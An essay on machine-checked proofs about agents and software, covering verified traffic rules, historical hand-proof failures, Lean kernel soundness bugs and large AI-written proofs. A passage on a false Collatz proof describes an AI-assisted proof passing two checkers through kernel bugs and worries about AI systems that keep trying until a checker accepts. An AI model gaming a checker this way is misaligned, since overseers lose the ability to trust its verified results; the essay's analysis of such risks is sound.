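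In GDT4MAS, a method by Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon, the developer starts by describing the agent's behaviour as a tree of goals, in which a main goal splits into smaller ones. In their example, an agent has to turn on the light in a room. It first enters the room, because a photoelectric cell should then switch on the light. If that fails, it uses the switch.

The developer also writes an invariant for the agent. Software then generates proof obligations, which are first-order formulas that must all be true for the design to be correct. They cover three requirements:

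- The agent preserves its invariant.
- Each plan achieves the goal it belongs to.
- The agent eventually does what it is supposed to do.

An automated prover handles each formula separately, so if the developer changes one part of the tree, the rest doesn't need a new proof. This reduces the repeated proof that worried Jilk. The prover may still fail to prove a true formula. *A new proof system to verify GDT agents* states that provers succeed "in most cases" and presents new rules for generating proof obligations so that they can prove more formulas.

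Moral rules often conflict, so an agent cannot always satisfy all of them. Mermet and Simon let a further rule, which they call ethical, set priorities. They then turn the whole set into one invariant:

1. The rule with higher priority must hold whenever it applies.
2. When it doesn't apply, the other rule must hold.
3. When both apply and some choice satisfies both, the agent must make such a choice.

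In one example, an agent controls the traffic light on a main road. One rule forbids the light to be green while the side road's light is green or orange. The other requires the main road's light to be green at all times. If the first rule has priority, the invariant is that the main light is orange or red while the side light is green or orange, and is green at all other times.

In another example, agent C has to tell A and B why a proposed meeting date doesn't suit him. There are four possible reasons:

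- *r*1: C has a date with A's wife.
- *r*2: C is ill.
- *r*3: A is bad at organizing meetings.
- *r*4: C has had an accident in a car that B lent him.

C should not hurt anyone and should not lie, and avoiding hurt has priority. *r*1 and *r*3 would hurt A, and *r*4 would hurt B. Mermet and Simon work out what C may tell A, and the same formulas also determine what he may tell B:

| True reason | C may tell A | C may tell B |
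|---|---|---|
| *r*1 | *r*2 or *r*4 | *r*1 |
| *r*2 | *r*2 | *r*2 |
| *r*3 | *r*2 or *r*4 | *r*3 |
| *r*4 | *r*4 | *r*1, *r*2 or *r*3 |

The column for A looks reasonable, but the specification doesn't cover what B might tell A. If C has a date with A's wife, C must lie to A and tell B the truth, since the news would not hurt B. A prover could show that an agent preserves this invariant, and A might still be hurt if B passes the news on.

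The paper derives these invariants but doesn't present a goal tree for either example, so it doesn't prove that any agent conforms. The transformation also requires each moral rule to restrict one variable at a time, so, as Mermet and Simon acknowledge, it can't express a rule that a car on ice must drive more slowly the more sharply it turns. In *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon extend the approach by using a system of values to order the moral rules.

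### The safe distance in Isabelle

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic describes a safe distance as one that avoids a collision if the vehicle in front brakes in an emergency, but gives no number. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) uses the theorem prover Isabelle to turn this description into formulas that software can evaluate. These formulas allow any combination of braking strengths, whereas the hand-proved RSS formula assumes that the car in front can brake harder than the follower. However, they assume that the follower reacts instantly.

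They divided the problem according to where the follower would stop:

- If it stops before the leader's starting position, there is no collision.
- If it stops at or beyond the leader's stopping position, there is a collision.
- If it stops in between, there is a collision only if the follower is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner than the leader, and the initial gap is at most (*v*ᵣ − *v*_f)² / 2(*b*ᵣ − *b*_f).

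Here *v* is speed and *b* is braking strength, with r for the rear car and f for the front car. The last formula corrects the earlier example where the RSS formula required a gap of only 6.25 m. In that example, the follower was 10 m/s faster than the leader and braked 4 m/s² harder, so the correct limit is 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m.

Isabelle proved the basic facts about quadratic equations automatically. In principle, a program can also find the distance formulas, because known procedures solve any problem of this type in real arithmetic. But this problem had seven variables and appeared too complex for the proof-producing procedure that Rizaldi and colleagues considered, so they worked out the cases themselves and wrote the main steps for Isabelle to check. Two of these steps took about 80 and 130 lines.

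They then proved that a checker using these formulas approves a distance exactly when no collision would follow, and used Isabelle to generate a program from the checker. They also built a second checker with a general method for finding polynomial roots, which needed almost no manual reasoning. On 3.9 million data points from US Highway 101, both classified 99.74% of the distances as safe. The hand-derived checker took 169 seconds and the general one 1,068, so the extra manual work made the program about six times as fast.

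The figure of 99.74% is too favourable to the drivers because humans cannot react instantly. The data also didn't include the cars' maximum braking, which Rizaldi and colleagues estimated from typical tyre friction. A third checker allowed for measurement errors and approved a distance only if it could show that the distance was safe for every value within the error range. With the largest error they tried, it approved 90.92%.

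Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the proofs under the same title in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library where anyone can download them and recheck them in Isabelle.

### "As soon as possible"

A year after the first paper, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues added reaction time and formalized part of the German rule on overtaking in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Adding reaction time increased the number of cases from three to five. While writing the formal proof, they found that they also had to distinguish whether the leader stops before or after the follower reacts.

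The German rule requires a driver not to endanger following traffic when moving left, to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and not to obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. The team included legal researchers, who analysed what these words mean. For example, an overtaking car may make a following driver slow down, provided that driver can do so safely. The engineers then wrote three temporal formulas:

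| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Don't endanger following traffic | always(begin-overtaking → safe distance to the rear) |
| Return as soon as possible | always(merging ↔ safe to return) |
| Don't obstruct the overtaken vehicle | always(finish-overtaking → safe distance to the rear) |

A formula like this remains vague until someone defines "merging" or "begin-overtaking" in terms of positions and speeds. The team wrote functions that detect lanes and the four stages of overtaking, and proved in Isabelle that key functions meet their definitions.

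They tried the resulting monitor on a manoeuvre from an existing planner for autonomous cars. The manoeuvre satisfied the first and third requirements but not the second, because the car did not merge as soon as it was safe. They then showed that the manoeuvre satisfied a weaker formula, always(merging → safe to return). This formula forbids merging too early but no longer requires the car to return, so a car that stayed in the left lane forever would satisfy it.

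The original formula was probably too strict. "Merging" is true only at the moment the car starts to move back, but it usually remains safe to return for some time afterwards, so the formula, read literally, would reject almost every successful overtaking. The team suggests that a logic with explicit time limits could relax the rule, for instance by giving the car a set number of seconds to begin its return.

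The proofs apply only to the monitor, which can assess a recorded journey or a planned manoeuvre but doesn't show that the planner will obey the rules next time. For this example, the team also replaced exact real numbers with the computer's rounded ones, so the proofs don't strictly cover the program that ran.

### How people and machines divide the work

| Case | What people supplied | What the machine did | What the proofs are about |
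|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Codes, ranking of outcomes, premise of obedience | Found short derivations | The codes |
| LogiKEy | Logics, norms, proof of faithfulness on paper | Found proofs, contradictions and models | The norms |
| GDT4MAS | Goal tree, moral rules, priorities | Generates proof obligations and tries to prove them | The agent's design |
| Safe distance | Definition of a collision, cases, main proof steps | Proved routine facts, checked every step, generated code | The formulas and the checker |
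| Overtaking | Legal analysis, formulas, definitions, main proof steps | Checked every step, generated code | Parts of the monitor |

The provers needed almost no human guidance on the codes and data protection norms, where the derivations were short. The traffic proofs needed much more because the mathematics was harder, although AI systems can now write many proofs of this kind. Even a better prover would not have checked whether the hospital robots are in fact obedient, because the proof takes their obedience as an axiom.

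## Are machine-checked proofs more reliable and cheaper than hand proofs?

Isabelle checked every step of the safe-distance proof. Human readers rarely do this; they follow the main idea, check the steps that look doubtful and trust the rest. That usually works in mathematics, but it has worked less well for proofs about computer systems, which are the closest precedent for hand proofs about agents.

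### Two published proofs that failed

Flight-control computers often run several copies of a program and compare the results, so their clocks must stay close together even when some clocks fail. In 1985 Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith published an algorithm for this. Each computer regularly reads all the clocks, substitutes its own reading for any that differ too much from it, and sets its clock to the average. Lamport and Melliar-Smith gave a detailed hand proof of a limit on how far apart the working clocks could drift.

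John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke later worked through that proof with EHDM, an early system for machine-checked proof. In *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (1993), they report flaws in the main induction and in four of its five supporting lemmas. The flaws came largely from approximations in which the original proof left out quantities that seemed too small to matter.

Approximation is risky in an induction because the same small error can occur at every step. Suppose a proof shows only that clocks within a distance δ of each other before a round are within δ plus one microsecond after it. With one round per second, the proven limit grows by 0.0864 seconds a day. Rushby and von Henke could still prove the real algorithm correct, but they had to adjust its assumptions and the constraints on its parameters.

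The second case, Chord, ended worse for the original design. Chord is a 2001 protocol that helps computers in a changing network find data. The computers form a ring in which each one stores the address of the next, and a maintenance procedure repairs the ring when computers join, leave or fail. Chord's designers advertised it as provably correct.

In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, Pamela Zave (2012) described the Chord protocol in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser checks every case up to a small size. She found that no published version of the protocol was correct. Even under the designers' own assumptions, some sequences of events left a ring that the protocol could never repair. None of the seven properties that the designers had called invariants was actually an invariant.

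Two cases can't show how often hand proofs fail, and researchers have more reason to write about a failure than about a proof that survives scrutiny. But experts wrote these proofs, and referees and many readers missed the errors. A company's proof about its own product will probably have fewer readers.

### Do proofs need readers?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that readers make a proof trustworthy. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. Most published theorems get little of this attention.

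De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that other people would not scrutinize proofs about programs, because such proofs are long and dull and nobody would want to build on them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to a verification system and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They thought the programmer would have little reason to believe the result.

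If proofs become reliable because people read and reuse them, this counts against hand proofs about agents as well as machine-checked ones. Few people would study a manufacturer's forty-page proof about a pill dispenser, and no mathematician would use it as a lemma.

The usual reply is that people can study the checker instead of each proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, traces this idea to Robin Milner, about half a century ago. In Milner's design, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the rules of inference can create a value of that type. The rest of the proof assistant may be large and full of bugs, but it can produce a theorem only by applying those rules. Lean also stores the complete proof, so a separate program can check it again.

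Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, extends the reply to AI, arguing that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past such a small program. The reply answers a good part of the 1979 argument, because a community does read the kernel and rely on it, but it also makes every proof depend on the kernel being right.

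### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

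The proof was wrong, and Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traces the error to a missing check in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define a type of object by listing the ways to construct it. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. When one type occurs inside another like this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If none of the constructors used a parameter of the definition, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. Someone could therefore put an ill-formed expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

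Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, and the false proof passed only a version that was a week out of date. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

A person is very unlikely to trigger this bug by an honest mistake, because Lean's ordinary front end rejects the faulty definition and the author has to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. An AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something is a greater concern. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs became known so close together, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

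The case also shows when a second checker helps. If two checkers each missed one accidental error in a thousand, independently of each other, together they would miss one in a million. But that calculation doesn't apply to an author who knows a bug in each checker, because a single proof can exploit both, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

Paulson doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble, and on 30 July he knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't quite refute Paulson's point about proofs that people were relying on. But they show that Lean's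 kernel and nanoda mostly have different bugs.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that came with Lean by October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Con-leche could also go wrong if the compiler or runtime underneath it has a bug, so another kernel runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, Rust.

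The software surrounding a proof checker's kernel can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few nonsensical lines that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as a checked proof of the theorem. The lines exploited a function that cuts text into pieces, and the kernel was not at fault. *Who Watches the Watchers*, by kirancodes, tests a compression program that had a correctness proof in Lean. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file triggered a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof assumed to be correct.

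### Questions to ask about a machine-checked proof

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out what else people should ask about AI-written Lean code, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). There are four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
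2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The axioms behind a Lean proof need checking because an author can add one that simply asserts the result. This is easy to check, since Lean can print the list of axioms behind any theorem. Checking that the code compiles may require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of Lean, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

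The first question is the hardest to automate. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

The statement is false, although it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

Somebody would discover this mistake when they tried to prove the statement and failed. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the statement easier to prove. For example, any robot would have satisfied the printed norm for the robot near the hole, so an AI prover could easily prove that the robot satisfies it, and any kernel would accept the proof.

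Statements can also be too long to check at a glance. In 2026 the company Axiom's AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have made the proof fail. That reasoning is less reassuring for norms, because it is easy to prove that an agent follows a norm that is too weak.

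The theorem that a machine checks is sometimes not the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Although six kernels accepted every file, 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The sample is small, but the errors were in the part that people have to check.

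A related complaint is about the proof rather than the statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that an AI system can turn a written argument into Lean code that compiles but follows a different argument, and they found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The written argument may therefore still contain errors after Lean has accepted the formal one. This matters less for an agent, because a developer needs a valid proof of the right statement, whether or not it resembles an earlier draft. But someone who reads the prose to learn why the agent conforms may learn the wrong reason.

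Machine checking is clearly better than hand proof at making sure that each step follows, which is where the clock and Chord papers failed. It removes much less of the risk that the definitions or the norm are wrong. Hand proofs have the same risk, although people who write them have to think about what each definition means.

### What a proof used to cost

The standard example of expensive verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the software that controls a computer's hardware, not the kernel of a proof assistant). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the ratio at eight to one for CompCert, a verified compiler.

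Changing the verified kernel also took a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, report in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that one new feature added less than 5% to the code but affected so many existing invariants that verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

These proofs were machine-checked and still took a lot of work. People had to write every step in enough detail for the proof assistant, which usually takes much longer than writing for a human reader. Until recently, a developer had to choose between a hand proof that might contain errors and a machine-checked proof that few had the resources to produce.

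### 180 million lines in a few weeks

An October 2026 study by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem changes this comparison. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks.

The researchers based each library's specification on existing fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which are small programs that feed a library random inputs and wait for a crash. Each test became a theorem that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB, not just the inputs tried so far. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the total as 239 entry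 points, meaning places where a test calls into a library.

No amount of random testing could establish what the theorems do, because there are about 10¹⁵⁴ different 64-byte inputs and the theorems cover inputs up to a million times as long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude, while working on the proofs, found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a memory buffer.

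The proofs are very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title, and OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. In one case, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof.

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Not given | Not given | 8 |
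| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| One target in the Anthropic study | 391 | About 630,000 | About 1,600 |

The projects proved different things, so the ratios are only a rough guide. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, which is much harder than showing that it doesn't crash. Claude's proofs are about compiled machine code, where one line of C becomes many instructions. Still, at seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, so nobody would have attempted it.

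Each theorem applies only to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. It covers only the named entry points, so a library may contain other bugs. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover problems with multithreading, code that a program loads while running, or misbehaving hardware. Anthropic could not prove every target, and has published the specifications of some of the unproved ones.

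Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the result, but it has released many of the proofs and invited others to check them. A sceptic can recheck those proofs in Rocq without trusting the company or the model, which is the advantage Milner's idea was meant to provide.

Other projects report similar savings. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days, mostly without help, to write the 13 million lines that Buzzard examined. The company Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with machine-checked evidence that the translation was right. This took about two person-days, while the company estimates that translating by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about a blockchain's fees that took four person-weeks in July 2025.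 Its developers now think AI agents could do more than 95% of that work. The last two comparisons rely on estimates, so they are weaker evidence than the finished proofs.

### Can developers now afford to prove every revision?

Jilk objected that developers would have to repeat the proof after every change to the code. For properties like those in the Anthropic study, this objection is now much weaker. Proving a revised program from scratch should take about as much work as the first proof, and often less, because much of the old proof can be reused. If AI can produce proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks, a developer who releases a new version of one component every month could probably have a new proof each time.

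Whether this extends to agents depends partly on where the specification comes from. "Does not crash" means the same for every library, and the fuzz tests already described how to call the code. A norm for a care robot has no such ready-made specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. This fits the EU AI Act and smart home cases, where the proofs were short and the problems were in the formulas. It also means that cheaper proofs help least with Jilk's complaint that the specification would keep changing.

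A developer also can't count on the prover succeeding by the release date. The safe course is to keep the old version running until the new one has a proof, which is practical for a pill dispenser but less so for a program that needs an urgent security fix.

Finished proofs need some upkeep even when the agent hasn't changed. When the site Artificial Wasteland moved its 26 files to a new release of Lean, two no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others relied on a different list of axioms. These problems are easy to repair in 26 files, but a manufacturer with millions of lines of proof would need AI to do it. Rechecking proofs of that size is also difficult. De Moura says the current method of running external kernels does not scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

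### Proofs that no person has read

In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than the 20,000-line verification that De Millo and colleagues imagined. They would have thought a proof like this worth very little. Six checkers accepted it. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), no person has read it. The checkers' acceptance is better evidence that such a theorem is true than the approval of a few tired referees would be.

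But people also want to be able to follow a proof about an agent, not just know that its conclusion is true. Bringsjord and colleagues chose natural deduction so that a robot's overseers could follow its reasoning. A 630,000-line proof about 391 lines of C is too long for anyone to follow.

Overseers lose information when they see only a prover's verdict. An engineer who has read the hand proof about the pill dispenser knows that replacing the prediction software is harmless but replacing the lock is not. An engineer told only that the system was "verified" would have to run the prover again to find out, and would have no warning before designing the change. Working through a proof also gives people a chance to notice odd assumptions. Rushby and von Henke learned that some lemmas were wrong, and they also came away with corrected assumptions and a clearer argument.

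After finding faults in the Chord protocol, Zave repaired it, identified an invariant that really holds and published two proofs of correctness. One is an informal proof for human readers, and the other uses automated analysis for networks up to a limited size. Developers could similarly ask an AI prover for both a machine-checked proof and a short account of the invariant and assumptions it rests on.

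The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe is a reason not to accept that account in prose alone. It would be safer to state the invariant formally and have the kernel check that it holds throughout every run and implies the norm. Overseers could then read the invariant and leave the details to the kernel. The dispenser's invariant is a single sentence about the lock, but a large program's might run to thousands of lines, and overseers would then understand little more than they do now.

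## What must be true of the world for the proof to cover the real agent?

However carefully a kernel checks a proof about the pill dispenser, the proof is about a formal model. Concluding that the dispenser beside a patient's bed obeys the norm takes a longer argument:

1. In the formal model, every run that satisfies the environment assumptions also satisfies the norm.
2. The environment assumptions hold at the bedside.
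3. The real dispenser does nothing that the model leaves out.
4. Therefore, the real dispenser obeys the norm.

A prover can establish line 1. Lines 2 and 3 are about physical objects and people, so someone has to support them with measurements, tests and inspections. If either is false, the theorem is still true, but nobody can conclude anything from it about the real dispenser.

### The premises, layer by layer

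Suppose the norm is that the dispenser must never give a dose to a sleeping patient, and that it uses a camera to tell whether the patient is asleep. The proof then depends on premises at several levels:

| Layer | Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as the model describes | An overheated chip changes a stored "asleep" to "awake" |
| Compiler and operating system | The machine runs the program that the developers verified | A compiler bug removes the check for sleep |
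| Sensors | The dispenser classifies the patient correctly | A blanket hides the patient's face |
| Meaning of terms | "Asleep" in the program covers what the norm's authors had in mind | The patient is unconscious with open eyes |
| Other people | Nobody interferes with the set-up | A visitor turns the camera towards the next bed |
| Physics | A tablet falls only when the motor turns | Someone knocks the dispenser and shakes a tablet loose |

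Developers can replace some of these premises with further proofs. For example, a verified compiler removes most of the premises in the second row, but its proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that programmers routinely assume that the hardware, operating system and compiler work, and that proofs about secure systems usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. Developers need to consider each assumption, even if they don't prove it.

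With a proof, the agent can break the norm only if a premise fails. Suppose engineers estimate that each of the six premises fails on at most one day in 10,000. The chance that at least one fails on a given day is then at most 6 in 10,000, even if the failures are related. The dispenser would therefore break its norm on at most about one day every four and a half years, on average. This figure depends on the six estimates being right and on nobody having overlooked a seventh premise.

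### Fetzer's argument that program verification is impossible

The philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program Verification* (1988), argued that the gap between the model and the machine makes a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. We can prove things about an algorithm by deduction. But a running program is part of a physical system, and we learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never makes us certain.

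Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that he had attacked a straw man, because researchers in the field did not promise an absolute guarantee, and that his argument would count equally against any research that analyses programs without running them. In a response printed below the letter, Fetzer compared the signatories to religious zealots. He also denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a program will do. By then the two sides disagreed much less about what a proof can show than about whether anyone had claimed that it could show more.

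Fetzer's main evidence that someone had was a sentence by Hoare. In a 1989 article about the dispute, the logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare as saying that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right if it means the surroundings, and Hoare is right if it means the model, but the proof is then only as useful as the model is accurate.

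Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, argued that nobody in any branch of applied mathematics can prove that a physical object matches its mathematical description, yet engineers rely on such descriptions when they have good evidence for them. Computers are a fairly favourable case because people designed them and understand how they work. Barwise was much less confident about models of a computer's surroundings and users. Many faults in finished software arise because its designers did not foresee a situation or a use. An adequate model might have to include what users believe and want, which Barwise considered far harder to model than the computer or the solar system. This is a serious problem for agents, since their norms are usually about what happens to people.

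In 2015 Selmer Bringsjord, a co-author of the hospital example, gave a more aggressive reply. He argued that Fetzer's position refutes itself, like an argument against a rule of inference that uses the same rule. The idea is presumably that Fetzer reasoned with a brain, which is also a physical system that can go wrong, so if the possibility of physical failure makes proofs about programs worthless, it makes his argument worthless too. That seems right against anyone who thinks such proofs are worthless. It has less force against the narrower claim in Fetzer's response to the letter, because one can trust both a proof and one's own reasoning without being certain of either.

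Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who believe that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of the verified kernel seL4 do not believe this. They still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

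Testing alone would not be enough either, because it can miss a failure that only a rare condition triggers. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence that the premises of a proof can fail in practice. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, running tests and simulating faulty networks and disks.

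| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
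| The distributed protocols | 0 | |

Of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer, five involved communication, three involved limits on resources such as memory, and three involved saving data to disk. In one of the disk bugs, Verdi's server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang.

Another Verdi bug appeared in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. If a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, the server trying to update it ran out of stack memory in this code and crashed. The proof did not cover how much stack memory the program would use.

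Chapar's proof was meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. But when the network duplicated a message, a user could see a reply even though the request it answered had disappeared. The developers responded that the guarantee holds if the network meets the stated assumptions about communication. They were right about the theorem, but the real network did not meet those assumptions.

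The specification bugs caused no wrong behaviour in the existing systems, but they would have let a faulty version pass verification. The researchers showed this for IronFleet by changing seven lines to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved.

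The empty last row is a success for verification, because distributed protocols are hard to get right and Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in them. When they sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the numbers directly, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. They also say that three verified systems and 16 bugs are a small basis for general conclusions.

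The interface components that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers built tests for them that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers of agents could likewise concentrate their tests on the parts that turn sensor readings into beliefs and decisions into movements, though those parts will often be much larger and harder to test.

### Do such proofs cover only intentions?

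The aircraft and robot studies verified a separate decision-making component, while other software handled perception and movement. Jilk objects that this kind of proof is about an agent's intentions, when people care about its actions and their consequences.

He imagines a component inside a larger agent that can output only "Good" or "Bad", depending on whether the agent will choose a good action. The norm requires the component to always output "Good". A program that ignores its input and always outputs "Good" satisfies this norm, and the proof is trivial. The developers have then built an agent with provably good intentions, but the rest of the software determines what the agent does.

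Jilk accepts that real layered designs are not this empty, but thinks they still leave out the hard part, connecting words to the world. An agent given the rule "never kill a human" needs a definition of killing, even if it recognizes humans perfectly. A list of methods and weapons will always be incomplete, and an agent that gains from a person's death will find a method that isn't on the list. The rule "do not cause a human's death" avoids the list but requires a definition of "cause", which raises questions about responsibility and acceptable risk.

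The main design Jilk criticizes comes from a 2013 article by Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster. They argue for proving what the agent chooses given its beliefs, and using other methods, such as testing, to check whether the beliefs are accurate and the commands have the right effects. Jilk himself says they discuss at length how hard it is to take consequences into account.

Charisi and colleagues, who include Dennis and Fisher, describe the same division of labour. They concede that a program can use a general ethical term only in a reduced form, preferably one with a single clear interpretation.

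I think such a proof is best judged by how much it leaves to unproved premises. For the component that always outputs "Good", the missing premise is that the agent behaves well whenever the component outputs "Good", which is what the proof was meant to establish. For an agent that stops when it believes there is an obstacle, the missing premises are that it detects obstacles and that its brakes work. Engineers can test each premise separately and estimate how often it fails. If the agent hits something, investigators know to examine the sensors and brakes first.

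Jilk's charge is fair when someone presents such a proof as showing that a robot never harms anyone. But it also applies to the runtime norm checker he proposes. If the checker reads raw sensor data, someone has to define "harm" in terms of patterns of light and motor movements, which Jilk considers a bleak prospect. If it reads interpreted data, such as "there is a person ahead", its proof also depends on the interpretation being correct. He accepts that layered designs can be useful in narrow, regulated domains, and his strongest objections concern general AI that has to work anywhere.

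### What perception errors do to a proved rule

Suppose developers have proved that a hospital delivery robot never drives towards a spot where it believes a person is standing. The robot meets 1,000 people a day, and its perception misses one in 10,000. If each miss leads to a violation, the robot breaks the intended norm, never to drive towards a person, about once every ten days, or 36 to 37 times a year. It does so without ever breaking the rule that the developers proved.

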